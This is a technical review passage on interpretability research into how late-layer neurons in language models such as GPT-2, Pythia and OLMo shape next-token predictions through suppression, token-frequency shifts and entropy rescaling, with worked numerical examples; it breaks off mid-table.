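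Looped models help separate a layer's position from its distance to the output. These models run one block of layers several times, and often run a final block once before producing a prediction. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), most of them have their prediction and suppression neurons in this final block, just before the output. Ouro is an exception, with these neurons in the repeated block. Its first layers must therefore start each new loop by turning a vector that already resembles a token prediction back into something the rest of the block can use.

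These results led Gurnee and colleagues to revise the earlier conclusion that MLPs build predictions by promoting concepts. They argue that late MLPs both promote and suppress concepts. The data in the 2022 paper had already suggested this, since some neurons in the last two layers had large negative effects on the leading token, but averaging over ten neurons and thousands of examples partly hid these effects.

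### Why suppression neurons fire when their tokens are likely

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, so they seem to lower the probability of the correct token. This is surprising because one would expect a neuron that suppresses years to be active where a year would make no sense.

A suppression neuron can be much more likely to fire before a year than before another token, even if a year usually doesn't follow when it fires. This explains part of the puzzle. Suppose years make up 0.5% of tokens, and the neuron fires before 90% of years and 1% of other tokens. It is 90 times as likely to fire before a year as before another token, but a year follows only 31% of the times it fires, because other tokens are so much more common. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons respond to contexts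 like these, where a token from the set is plausible but not certain.

Whether the suppression helps depends on what the model would have predicted without it. Let p be the total probability that the model would give to the set, and q the share of such contexts in which the next token really is in the set. If the neuron lowers every logit in the set by d, the expected loss changes by

q d + log(1 − p + p e^(−d))

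For small d this is approximately (q − p) d, so the neuron lowers the loss if the model was giving the set too much probability. Suppose the model gives years a total probability of 80% in contexts where a year follows 60% of the time. Lowering all the year logits by 0.98 brings the total down to 60% and reduces the expected loss by 0.10 nats. If the model had already given years the correct 60%, the same suppression would increase the loss by 0.12 nats.

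A neuron can therefore fire mostly before years, lower their probability each time and still improve the predictions. Suppression could be a form of hedging, but to show that it is, researchers would have to measure p with the neuron ablated and compare it with q in the contexts where the neuron fires. Gurnee and colleagues report how active the neurons are before different next tokens, which doesn't provide this comparison. They also mention a connection with self-repair, in which later components offset a change made to earlier ones.

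### The ensemble hypothesis

GPT-2 Medium has several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. This seems wasteful, since one neuron with larger output weights could apply the same shift. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the neurons work as an ensemble: each makes a somewhat different error in estimating whether, say, a year comes next, and together they give a better-calibrated estimate. The arithmetic of such an ensemble is simple, because the neurons' contributions to the logits add up. If k estimates each have error variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, their average has error variance

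σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Ten neurons with independent errors would cut the variance to a tenth. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the ten would cut it only to 55%, and adding more neurons would hardly help. High correlations are quite plausible, since neurons in the same layer read the same residual stream. The hypothesis therefore depends on how correlated the errors are, which Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure.

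They list four other possible reasons for near-duplicate neurons in general. Training penalises large weights, which could favour spreading a computation over several neurons, although splitting a neuron in two duplicates its input weights while lowering the penalty on its output weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could also encourage redundancy, though these models applied it after the MLP and not to individual neurons. Some duplicates might be left over from earlier in training, and others might agree only on common inputs and respond to different rare ones. A comparison of weights found very few exact duplicates, which fits the last explanation and an ensemble equally well.

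In a partial test, Lad and colleagues collected passages, half of which continued with the suffix "ing" and half of which didn't. They trained simple linear classifiers to distinguish the two from the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL. Every classifier that used a group of neurons did better than any that used a single neuron, and some that used groups of prediction neurons were more accurate than the model's own top prediction. The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons, which again shows that these neurons carry information about when their tokens are likely.

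This support is weaker than it first appears, because a classifier with more inputs usually does better even if the inputs' errors are strongly correlated. The comparison with the model is also uneven. The classifier is trained to choose between just two options, while the model's top prediction has to beat every other token in the vocabulary. The experiment also measured what a classifier can extract from the activations, which might differ from the effect those activations have through the neurons' fixed output weights.

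A proper test would need to measure how correlated the neurons' errors are across contexts where they could plausibly fire. It would also need to ablate the neurons one at a time and then several together, each time comparing the set's total probability with how often its tokens actually appear. If the hypothesis is right, removing one neuron should do little harm, and calibration for the set should get steadily worse as more are removed. If the neurons are plain copies, removing some might only make the model shift the set's logits by too little, and scaling up one remaining neuron would correct this.

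### Gated neurons can push either way

In GPT-2, the sign of the skew tells suppression from prediction because activations are never strongly negative: the lowest value GELU can produce is about −0.17. In gated MLPs they can be. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined what this means for classifying neurons by weights. A neuron in Llama or in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, adds the following to the residual stream:

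Swish(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out

Swish, a function similar to GELU, produces a large output only when its input is positive, so w_gate mostly controls whether the neuron fires. The sign of w_in · x then determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output weights. If it is negative, a neuron whose weights seem to promote years will suppress them.

The skew can't settle whether a neuron is a prediction neuron or a suppression neuron. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's output unchanged for every input, because the two minus signs cancel, but it turns a positive skew into a negative one. The same function can therefore look like either type, depending on which of two equivalent sets of weights training produced.

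Kurtosis doesn't have this problem, and it still identifies neurons with a specific function in gated models. Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts in Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama and 95% of those in OLMo.

To estimate the missing sign, Gerstner and Schütze multiply the skew by the cosine similarity between w_in and w_gate. If these two vectors point the same way, w_in · x should tend to be positive whenever the gate is open. They warn that this estimate isn't very reliable. In their data, the two vectors are nearly perpendicular in most neurons, so the cosine is a weak indicator of the usual sign.

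With this rule, 1,319 of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B count as prediction neurons and 410 as suppression neurons. Another 1,000 count as partition neurons because Gerstner and Schütze set the variance threshold to give that number. All three types occur mainly in the final layers, as in GPT-2, though partition neurons do so less consistently. The totals aren't comparable with those for other models because the kurtosis cut-off here was above 230, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used 10 when they examined skew in the last layers. The ratio of prediction to suppression neurons also depends on the sign rule.

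Running text through the model is more reliable than comparing weights, but slower. Gerstner and Schütze recorded neuron activations on 20 million tokens of OLMo's training data, which took about 25 hours on one graphics processor, while comparing the weights took less than a minute. Neuron 28.4737's output weights favour "review". Its largest positive activation was 13.75 and its largest negative one only −2.25, so it is a prediction neuron in practice. Neuron 30.10972 mainly promotes "when", because its output weights point away from "when" and its strongest activations are negative. In GPT-2, those weights would make it a suppression neuron.

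Neuron 31.9634 is harder to classify because no single label based on its weights could cover both of its effects on "again". Its output weights point away from "again", and the sign rule counts it as a prediction neuron because w_in and w_gate point in nearly opposite directions. Yet its largest activation is positive and pushes "again" down, often after punctuation where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". Where "again" would be a natural continuation, such as after "once", the neuron has a weak negative activation and pushes "again" up.

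### Enrichment and depletion

Because output weights alone weren't enough to classify neurons, Gerstner and Schütze also looked at how each neuron's output relates to its input. An enrichment neuron detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron removes the direction it detects. In the conditional versions of both, the gate responds to something other than that direction. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen "review" only where the model predicts a verb. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and w_in determines the amount and sign. An orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction that it doesn't read.

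The classes follow from two cosine similarities, with 0.5 as the cut-off. The table shows the numbers for OLMo-7B, along with how many neurons in each class have one of the output roles from Gurnee and colleagues:

| Class | Output weights point | Neurons | Prediction | Suppression | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | with w_in and along w_gate | 260 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional enrichment | with w_in only | 122,347 | 62 | 0 | 179 |
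| Depletion | against w_in and along w_gate | 847 | 187 | 0 | 112 |
| Conditional depletion | against w_in only | 12,483 | 87 | 1 | 37 |
| Proportional change | along w_gate only | 23,942 | 136 | 206 | 155 |
| Orthogonal output | along neither | 192,377 | 826 | 203 | 516 |

("Along w_gate" includes both the same and the opposite direction.)

Across all 12 gated models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, early and middle layers tend towards enrichment and the last few towards depletion. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches half. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Late layers have relatively few neurons that write along a direction they read, and these are more often depletion or proportional change neurons. Some models also have many conditional depletion neurons between the enrichment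 and depletion layers. In the 16-layer OLMo-1B, they make up 17% of the neurons in layer 9.

Depletion compares what a neuron reads with what it writes, while suppression refers only to its effect on tokens. A neuron that detected evidence for a year and then lowered the year logits could be both, and the firing pattern that Gurnee and colleagues found would fit such a neuron well. In OLMo-7B, no depletion neuron counts as a suppression neuron, while more than a third count as prediction or partition neurons. The lack of overlap with suppression may be partly an artefact of the sign rule, since the rule counts depletion neuron 31.9634 as a prediction neuron.

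GPT-2 doesn't fit this picture neatly either, because its neurons with opposed input and output weights are mostly in the early layers, far from its suppression neurons. So a late GPT-2 neuron that suppresses years must usually detect that a year is likely by reading a different direction from the one it writes to. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that late depletion neurons in gated models remove information that is no longer needed to predict the next token, but their evidence comes from weights and a few selected neurons. They left the ablations that could confirm this to future work.

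## June 2024: neurons that shift the output towards or away from token frequency

Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer for neurons that act on the whole vocabulary, not just a small set of tokens such as years or opening parentheses. These neurons, which they called token frequency neurons, raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency. Unlike the final bias in GPT-2 Small, they can shift the logits by a different amount in each context.

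They hypothesized that models use these neurons to regulate confidence. A model could lower its confidence by moving its output towards the unigram distribution and raise it by moving away from it.

### Uncertain predictions lie closer to the unigram distribution

Most of the work on these neurons uses Pythia 410M, a 24-layer model trained on the Pile. Because the Pile had been public, Stolfo and colleagues could count token frequencies in the model's training data. Across 10,000 tokens of text, they found a correlation of −0.63 between the entropy of the model's output and D_KL(P_freq‖P_model). Less confident predictions tended to be closer to the unigram distribution.

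Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic alone. If a model gives probability p to a token that makes up 5% of the corpus, the divergence is smallest when all other tokens share the remaining probability in proportion to their frequencies. Even then, it is 0.49 nats for p = 0.5 and 4.2 nats for p = 0.99. A very confident prediction is always far from the unigram distribution, so any model whose confidence varies should show a negative correlation. The correlation is therefore a good reason to look for a mechanism, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Showing that the model falls back on token frequencies in particular would require comparing its uncertain predictions with what simply flattening its confident ones would produce.

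### Removing only the frequency part of a neuron's effect

To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues ablate each one while holding fixed the logits' component along the frequency direction v_freq, the vector of centred log token frequencies. In a made-up vocabulary where "the", "dog" and "quokka" have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this direction is (0.83, 0.14, −0.96). The test has four steps:

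1. Run the model on a text and record the logits l at each position.
2. Mean-ablate the neuron, which gives new logits l′ and the total effect, TE.
3. Restore the original component along the frequency direction: l̃ = l′ + [(l · v_freq − l′ · v_freq) / ‖v_freq‖²] v_freq
4. Compute the direct effect, DE, from the change in loss between l and l̃.

The adjusted logits l̃ have the same dot product with v_freq as the original ones, so the third step undoes the ablation's effect along that direction. The factor in square brackets is the slope of the best-fitting line in a plot of the logit changes against log frequency, and it corresponds to the multiplier *a* in logit adjustment. The difference between l and l̃ is the part of the neuron's effect that this line doesn't explain. The frequency-mediated share is 1 − DE/TE.

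Suppose that, compared with its average output, a neuron currently lowers the logit of "the" by 0.5 and raises those of "dog" by 0.2 and "quokka" by 0.3. The model's final probabilities for the three tokens are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The slope is −0.41, so the frequency part of the neuron's effect is (−0.34, −0.06, 0.40) and the rest is (−0.16, 0.26, −0.10). If the next token is "the", mean ablation changes the loss by 0.053 nats. With the frequency part restored, the change is 0.029, so the mediated share at this position is 46%. If the next token is "quokka", the two changes are 0.75 and 0.029, and the share is 96%. The share therefore depends on both the neuron and the text, so one needs to average the loss changes over a lot of text before dividing.

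The share can also be negative. If a neuron's frequency part pushes the true token down while the rest of its output pushes it up, the two partly cancel. Ablating the whole neuron might then change the loss by only 0.02 nats, while ablating the neuron but restoring its frequency part changes the loss by 0.06 nats. The share would be 1 − 0.06/0.02 = −2.

One weakness is that the dot product gives every vocabulary entry the same weight, so the tens of thousands of rare tokens largely determine the slope, even though the loss depends mostly on the few tokens likely in a given context. Tokens that never appear in the corpus sample also cause a problem because their log frequency is minus infinity and any estimate for them is somewhat arbitrary.

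### Results in three models

For Pythia 410M and GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues measured the effects on 25,600 tokens of text (100 sequences of 256 tokens) from C4, a large collection of web pages. They used the Pile only to count token frequencies for the Pythia models. OpenAI didn't release GPT-2's training data, so they estimated its token frequencies from a random 500-million-token sample of OpenWebText, an open imitation of that data.

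| Model | Source of token frequencies | Highest frequency-mediated shares | Effect on the divergence from the unigram distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | the Pile | roughly 0.6 | similar to some entropy neurons |
| Pythia 1B | the Pile | about 0.6 | similar to entropy neurons |
| GPT-2 Small | OpenWebText sample | about 0.6 | much smaller than that of entropy neurons |

The five neurons selected as examples, all from the last layer of Pythia 410M, are 23.87, 23.417, 23.730, 23.2017 and 23.3412. Restoring the frequency component clearly reduced each neuron's effect on the loss. This is fairly strong evidence that the frequency direction matters for these neurons, because the test intervenes on the logits instead of relying on similarity between weight vectors.

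With a share of 0.6, the direct effect is still 40% as large as the total effect, so these neurons only approximately fit Stolfo and colleagues' definition. They might also affect particular groups of tokens, as prediction and suppression neurons do, or the scale of the final normalisation. The test includes all of these effects in the direct effect.

The effects are also small, as one would expect from single neurons among thousands. In Pythia 410M, no final-layer neuron changes the divergence by as much as 0.15 nats on average, and in Pythia 1B none changes it by more than about 0.04. The divergence can reach about 20 nats at individual positions, so token frequency neurons could have a large influence on confidence only if several of them acted together. The experiments don't test this, because they ablate neurons one at a time.

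In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons, which act through the normalisation scale, change the divergence much more than token frequency neurons do, and Stolfo and colleagues conclude that token frequency neurons may matter less in that model. In the two Pythia models, the two kinds of neuron have effects of similar size, partly because entropy neurons are weaker in Pythia than in GPT-2. The proxy corpus probably doesn't explain this difference between the models. Errors in its frequency estimates would lower a neuron's mediated share by counting some of its frequency effect as direct, but they would hardly make entropy neurons look stronger.

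Some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B have clearly negative shares. The lowest, in GPT-2 Small, is about −3, which means that the direct effect is four times the total effect. These neurons also move the output considerably along the frequency direction, but the rest of their output mostly cancels the effect on the loss. A search for high positive shares finds neurons whose effect on the loss depends on their frequency component, so it misses these neurons even though that component is strong.

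### Neuron 23.417 pushes common tokens down

Stolfo and colleagues examined neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M more closely. When its activation rises, the model's output moves towards the unigram distribution and the output's entropy increases. They showed this by ablating the neuron at positions where the model's top prediction was correct. Without the neuron, the output at these positions tended to be further from the unigram distribution and more confident, and the loss tended to be slightly lower.

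The neuron's output weights project negatively onto the frequency direction, so it lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This surprised Stolfo and colleagues, since one would expect a neuron that moves the output towards the unigram distribution to promote common tokens. They concluded that the model must, on average, predict common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies, so moving towards the unigram distribution would require suppressing them.

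Suppressing common tokens can bring an output closer to the unigram distribution. The table illustrates this with a made-up vocabulary of "the", "dog" and "quokka", which have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It shows two predictions with shifts of −0.5 and +0.5 times log frequency.

| Shift | "the" | "dog" | "quokka" | Entropy (nats) | D_KL(P_freq‖P_model) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model favours "the" | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
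| −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| +0.5 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Model favours "quokka" | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 2.22 |
| −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 2.87 |
| +0.5 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.60 |

The most common token in this vocabulary is "the", with a corpus frequency of 0.6. If a model gives it a probability of 0.90, pushing common tokens down spreads the prediction out and brings it closer to the corpus frequencies. If the model's top prediction is "quokka", the same push makes the prediction more confident and moves it further from those frequencies. Whether the neuron raises or lowers confidence therefore depends on both the sign of its output weights and the prediction it acts on.

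As with the expected loss, a small shift *a* changes the divergence by approximately

a × (average log frequency under the model's prediction − average log frequency under the unigram distribution)

The second average is −0.90 in the example. The first is −0.60 when the model favours "the" and −2.18 when it favours "quokka", which explains why the two cases need opposite shifts. Entropy follows a different rule. It changes by approximately

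−a × Cov(log P_model, log P_freq)

where the covariance weights each token by its probability under the model. A negative shift raises entropy if the tokens that the model considers likely are also the common ones.

The two rules usually agree, but they can conflict. Suppose the model gives "dog" 0.90, "quokka" 0.08 and "the" 0.02. A shift of −0.5 raises entropy from 0.38 to 0.46 nats, mostly because "quokka" gains on "dog". It also raises the divergence from 1.73 to 1.94, because "the" becomes even less likely. The model has therefore become less confident as measured by entropy but more confident as measured by divergence. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of confidence and that both measures are only rough proxies for it.

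In the paper's plot for neuron 23.417, ablation changes entropy by about −0.4 to 0.2 nats, so the neuron seems to lower entropy at some positions even in ordinary text. We would expect this if the effect depends on which token the model gives the highest probability.

### Does the model overpredict common tokens?

The negative projection doesn't by itself show that the model is biased towards common tokens, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

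Training should remove most of an average bias of this kind. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, notes that if a model has a learned output bias for each token, then at any point where the gradient of the loss is zero, its average prediction must equal the token frequencies in the training data. Pythia has no bias for each token, but like GPT-2 it has a bias β in its final LayerNorm. Setting the gradient with respect to β to zero gives a weaker condition:

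Σ_v (average P_model(v) − P_freq(v)) u_v = 0

Cho and colleagues found that the unembedding rows u_v encode frequency along a common direction. If some direction d satisfies u_v · d ≈ log P_freq(v), multiplying the condition by d shows that the average log frequency of the model's predictions must match that of the corpus. A model that systematically favoured common tokens could lower its loss by changing β.

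The optimiser can interfere with this. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides each update by a running estimate of the recent gradient size. When a rare token finally appears, that estimate jumps, which shrinks the upward step for the token. The many small downward steps afterwards shrink less and less as the estimate decays. For a simplified version of Adam in which the token appears at regular intervals, Kar shows that its probability settles at a fraction of its true frequency that approaches

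κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = (1 − β₂) / (token frequency × batch size)

The constant β₂ sets how slowly the estimate decays and is unrelated to the bias β. The fraction is 0.77 for κ = 1 and 0.03 for κ = 10. A small language model trained on artificial data with β₂ = 0.95 gave rare tokens roughly a fifteenth of their proper probability (a geometric mean), while β₂ = 0.999 almost removed the effect.

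Any probability that rare tokens lose goes to other tokens, so this bias has the direction that Stolfo and colleagues propose, but it is probably far too small to explain neuron 23.417. With β₂ = 0.95 and two million tokens per batch, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens that occur less than once per 40 million tokens. Even if these rare tokens lost nearly all their probability, common tokens would gain almost nothing.

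Macocco and colleagues conclude that Pythia-12B predicts frequent words too often, but their result is also compatible with probabilities that are exactly right. They plotted how often each token was the model's top prediction against its frequency in Wikipedia text, both on logarithmic scales. The slope was 1.35, where 1 would mean that the two rise in proportion. However, top predictions overstate common tokens even in a perfect model. If "the" follows some phrase 30% of the time and hundreds of nouns share the other 70%, the top prediction after that phrase is always "the".

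A simpler explanation for 23.417 is that it is most active where the model leans towards common tokens. Mean ablation measures what the neuron does beyond its average output, so its shift at each position is a = b(n − n̄), where n is its activation, n̄ the mean activation and b a constant that is negative for 23.417. Averaged over all positions, the neuron changes the divergence by approximately

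b × Cov(n, average log frequency under the model's prediction)

The average over the unigram distribution drops out because n − n̄ is zero on average. A neuron with negative b therefore brings the output closer to the unigram distribution if it tends to fire when the model favours common tokens. This holds whether or not the model overpredicts common tokens overall, so mean ablation at all positions couldn't distinguish the two cases.

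The choice of positions could add to the effect. The plot for 23.417 covers only positions where the model's top prediction was correct, and correctly predicted tokens are probably more common than average, since punctuation and function words are often easy to predict. In such contexts, suppressing common tokens brings the output closer to the unigram distribution, much as in the first half of the table.

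A late neuron that pushes common tokens down could still be useful even if the model's final predictions aren't biased. A neuron like 23.417 might correct an intermediate state of the network by helping to outweigh the outlier entries that Macocco and colleagues found to promote common tokens in nearly every context. They suggest that future work should connect these entries with token frequency neurons. A first step would be to check whether the output weights of 23.417 are large in the outlier entries of Pythia 410M and opposite in sign to those entries.

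### On repeated text, the neuron makes the model more confident

Stolfo and colleagues also tested the neurons on text that a model can predict by copying. They took 100 sequences of 100 tokens each and joined each sequence to a copy of itself. In the second copy, certain attention heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it.

They tracked six token frequency neurons, the five from the main experiment and 23.2952. During the second copy, 23.417, 23.3412, 23.2017 and 23.87 became substantially more active on average. To find out what this extra activation did, they clipped it by resetting a neuron's activation to its reference mean only where it exceeded that mean. Clipping 23.417, 23.3412 or 23.87 raised the entropy of the output, by up to roughly 10%, compared with clipping the other three neurons and ten randomly chosen ones.

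Since removing the extra activation raises entropy, the activation must have been lowering it. Neuron 23.417 therefore makes the model more confident on repeated text, although it makes the model less confident in the main experiment. The loss changes are consistent with this. Clipping 23.417 slightly increased the loss on tokens that the model had predicted well and reduced it, by larger amounts, on tokens that it had predicted badly. Stolfo and colleagues note that this is the reverse of what they saw with the main entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small. They take this as a sign that different mechanisms balance the output at different levels, but they don't discuss the conflict with their description of 23.417.

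The frequency shift might resolve the conflict. Suppose the first copy contained "quokka" and the model now gives it a probability of 0.90, with the rest on more common words such as "dog" and "the". Suppressing common tokens then raises "quokka" to 0.94 and lowers entropy from 0.38 to 0.24 nats, as in the second half of the table. A neuron with fixed output weights can therefore make the model less confident in a common word and more confident in a copied rare one.

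This would explain the average only if positions with relatively rare copied tokens outweigh the rest, which is uncertain because repeated web text also contains many common tokens. The explanation would be easy to test. If it is right, clipping the neuron should raise entropy mainly where the copied token is rarer than its competitors. At those positions, clipping should also bring the output closer to the unigram distribution, because the neuron's activity had been moving the output away from it.

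The two experiments differ in other ways that could matter. One included only correct predictions in ordinary text, while the entropy results for repeated text are averages over all sequences at each position. Clipping removes only above-average activation, whereas full mean ablation also raises below-average activations. Finding out which difference is responsible would require applying the same ablation to both texts and grouping positions by how common the favoured token is.

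Exactly repeated text is also an unusual setting for judging confidence, because the copied token is always correct unless the model copies from the wrong place. More confidence in copying therefore almost never increases the loss, and a neuron that adds this confidence may be doing what a well-calibrated model should do. In natural text, a repeated phrase can continue differently the second time. After "Mr. Smith", for example, a second "Mr." might introduce someone else, and the extra confidence in "Smith" would increase the loss.

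### Whether 23.417 hedges

Stolfo and colleagues conclude that neurons that lower confidence hurt performance on correct predictions and improve it on wrong ones, as hedging should. They show both effects for entropy neurons. For neuron 23.417 on ordinary text, the plot contains only correct predictions, so it shows only the harm. On repeated text, the neuron's extra activation does the opposite of hedging.

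A frequency shift also can't hedge equally well against every mistake. If the next token is v, a shift changes the loss by

log Σ_w P_model(w) P_freq(w)^a − a log P_freq(v)

Only the second term depends on v, so a negative shift raises rare tokens the most. When the model in the example gives "the" a probability of 0.90, a shift of −0.5 increases the loss by 0.06 nats if "the" is correct. It reduces the loss by 0.29 nats if "dog" comes next and by 0.84 if "quokka" does. If the alternative is always "dog", the shift lowers the average loss once "the" is wrong more than 17% of the time. If it is always "quokka", the threshold is 7%. When a model splits most of its probability between two very common tokens, such as a comma and "and", the shift barely changes their relative odds and moves probability to rare words that may not fit the context.

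Whether 23.417 reduces the loss overall therefore depends on how well its activation tracks the contexts in which the model gives rare tokens too little probability. Neither the total effect nor the box plots comparing the five neurons show whether it does. The box plots leave out outliers, such as the rare large losses that hedging should prevent. Finding out requires measuring the signed change in loss over ordinary text, separately for right and wrong predictions and for common and rare true tokens. This would take little more work than the experiments that Stolfo and colleagues ran.

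The results also leave open what makes 23.417 fire. The experiments describe the neuron's effect on the output in detail, but they show only one thing that activates it, which is repeated text. If it responds to a signal that the model is uncertain, the confidence interpretation becomes much more plausible. But it might instead respond to, say, a type of document in which rare words are more frequent. It would then be adjusting the model's vocabulary to the text, and the changes in entropy would be a side effect.

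The signs of the other selected neurons also matter, but Stolfo and colleagues report a sign only for 23.417, whose projection is negative. Pythia's MLPs are ungated, so a neuron's activation is hardly ever below zero, and its shift can fall below its average only until the activation reaches zero. To move far in both directions along the frequency direction, the model would therefore need some neurons that promote common tokens and others that suppress them.

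## 2024: how a frequency shift differs from rescaling all the logits

A model can lower its confidence without favouring common or rare tokens by dividing all its logits by the same number. Entropy neurons do roughly this through the final normalisation. Their effect on entropy can look much like that of token frequency neurons, but the two kinds correct different errors.

### Large neurons with almost no effect on the logits

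Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, noticed neurons of this kind while building a tool to visualize how information flows through GPT-2. On 100 factual prompts, each of the last six layers of GPT-2 Medium had at least one neuron that ranked among the layer's 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, yet the logit lens turned those weights into unusually flat distributions over the vocabulary. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and guessed that they add a sort of constant bias, but didn't test this by intervening on them.

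Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons independently. Training penalises large weights, so they expected neurons with large weights to be doing something useful. In one of their GPT-2 Medium models, neuron 23.945 had the 15th-largest weights, but its effects on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron. A uniform shift in the logits cancels in the softmax, so the neuron seemed to do nothing useful despite its large weights.

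When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the entropy neuron's activation at higher and higher values, the denominator of the final normalisation and the entropy of the output both rose sharply, while the rank of the true next token hardly changed. The loss rose when the model had been underconfident and fell when it had been overconfident. Raising the activation of neuron 22.2882, whose output weights point in almost the opposite direction (cosine −0.89), lowered entropy. Gurnee and colleagues warned that forcing an activation doesn't show how a model uses the neuron on ordinary text. They also saw cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy, which they didn't explain.

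### Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores

Stolfo and colleagues worked out the mechanism in GPT-2 Small using a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix. The decomposition splits the 768-dimensional hidden state into 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value, the factor by which the matrix scales a vector in that direction. The values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th, so the last dozen directions have almost no influence on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space, and the six entropy neurons they studied write almost exclusively into it.

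Output in these directions still lengthens the hidden state, and with it the denominator of the final normalisation. Let r be the length of the rest of the state, c what it already contains along the neuron's null-space direction, and m what the neuron adds there. The total length is

√(r² + (c + m)²)

With r = 100, c = 0 and m = 75, the state's length grows from 100 to 125. Every other component's contribution to the logits shrinks by a fifth, as if the model had divided its logits by 1.25. If c were −75, the same output would cancel it, shorten the state from 125 to 100 and make the prediction more confident. This may be why a higher activation sometimes lowered entropy in the earlier experiments.

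Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the effect runs through the normalisation by mean-ablating each neuron with and without letting the denominator change. Letting it change made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For entropy neurons, the denominator accounted for about 80% of the effect on the loss in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. The 60% found for token frequency neurons refers to a different path.

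A stronger test is to remove the mechanism. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced LayerNorm's changing denominators in GPT-2 models with fixed numbers while fine-tuning the models. Mean-ablating any of the top three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the modified model. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the neurons but didn't disable them. The modified model was also worse calibrated and more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 nats instead of 2.86. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons is only part of the reason, since the rest of the network also had to adapt to the lack of normalisation.

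The mechanism also appears when researchers study directions in the hidden state instead of single neurons. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, which describes a hidden state as a sum of learned directions, most of them inactive at any one time. Removing one pair of directions that overlap with the null space lowered the output's entropy, and the effect shrank considerably when they froze the normalisation scale. Other directions in the null space had hardly any effect on entropy. Some of them may serve a different purpose, since *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) connects the same part of the hidden state with attention heads that attend to the first token when their usual function doesn't apply.

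### Why the share is lower in some models

Stolfo and colleagues suggest dropout as a partial explanation. Dropout randomly switches off entries of the residual stream during training, which encourages redundancy and could leave the unembedding with unneeded directions. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout. The unembedding of the version trained with dropout had lower singular values overall, with the widest gap among the ten or so smallest. So dropout seems to enlarge the null space, at least in this small model. It is less clear whether dropout also produces more or stronger entropy neurons, because the comparison covers only the unembedding.

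A second possibility is that "null space" describes some models poorly. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested the 5% of unembedding directions with the smallest singular values in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. As expected, changing the hidden state along these directions moved the logits less than a random change of the same length. But it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much as the random change did on average, even with the normalisation scale held fixed.

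The two measurements disagree because the size of a logit change counts all tokens equally, whereas the prediction depends mostly on a few likely ones. If "cup" and "glass" are the two leading candidates, a small change in the difference between their logits can determine which is ranked first. Xu found that a large share of the difference between the top two candidates lies along these weakest directions.

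The experiment replaced everything the hidden state contained in those directions, rather than the output of particular neurons, and it didn't include GPT-2. In the Pythia models, the singular values decline smoothly, without the sharp drop that Stolfo and colleagues saw in GPT-2 Small. Pythia may therefore lack directions that an entropy neuron can write into without directly affecting the logits. Part of the neuron's output would then directly affect the choice between leading candidates, which would fit the lower share.

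### The same prediction after three different changes

Prediction and suppression neurons change the output in yet another way, by moving only the logits of their own token set. The three mechanisms are easiest to tell apart by what they do to the difference between two tokens' logits, z_v − z_w:

- Rescaling turns the difference into b (z_v − z_w), where b is below one if confidence falls.
- A frequency shift turns it into (z_v − z_w) + a log(P_freq(v) / P_freq(w)).
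- A suppression neuron that lowers its set by d turns it into (z_v − z_w) − d if only v belongs to the set, and leaves it alone if both tokens do or neither does.

In a made-up corpus, the tokens "quokka", "dog" and "the" have frequencies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Change | "quokka" | "dog" | "the" | Entropy (nats) | D_KL(P_freq‖P_model) (nats) |
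|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
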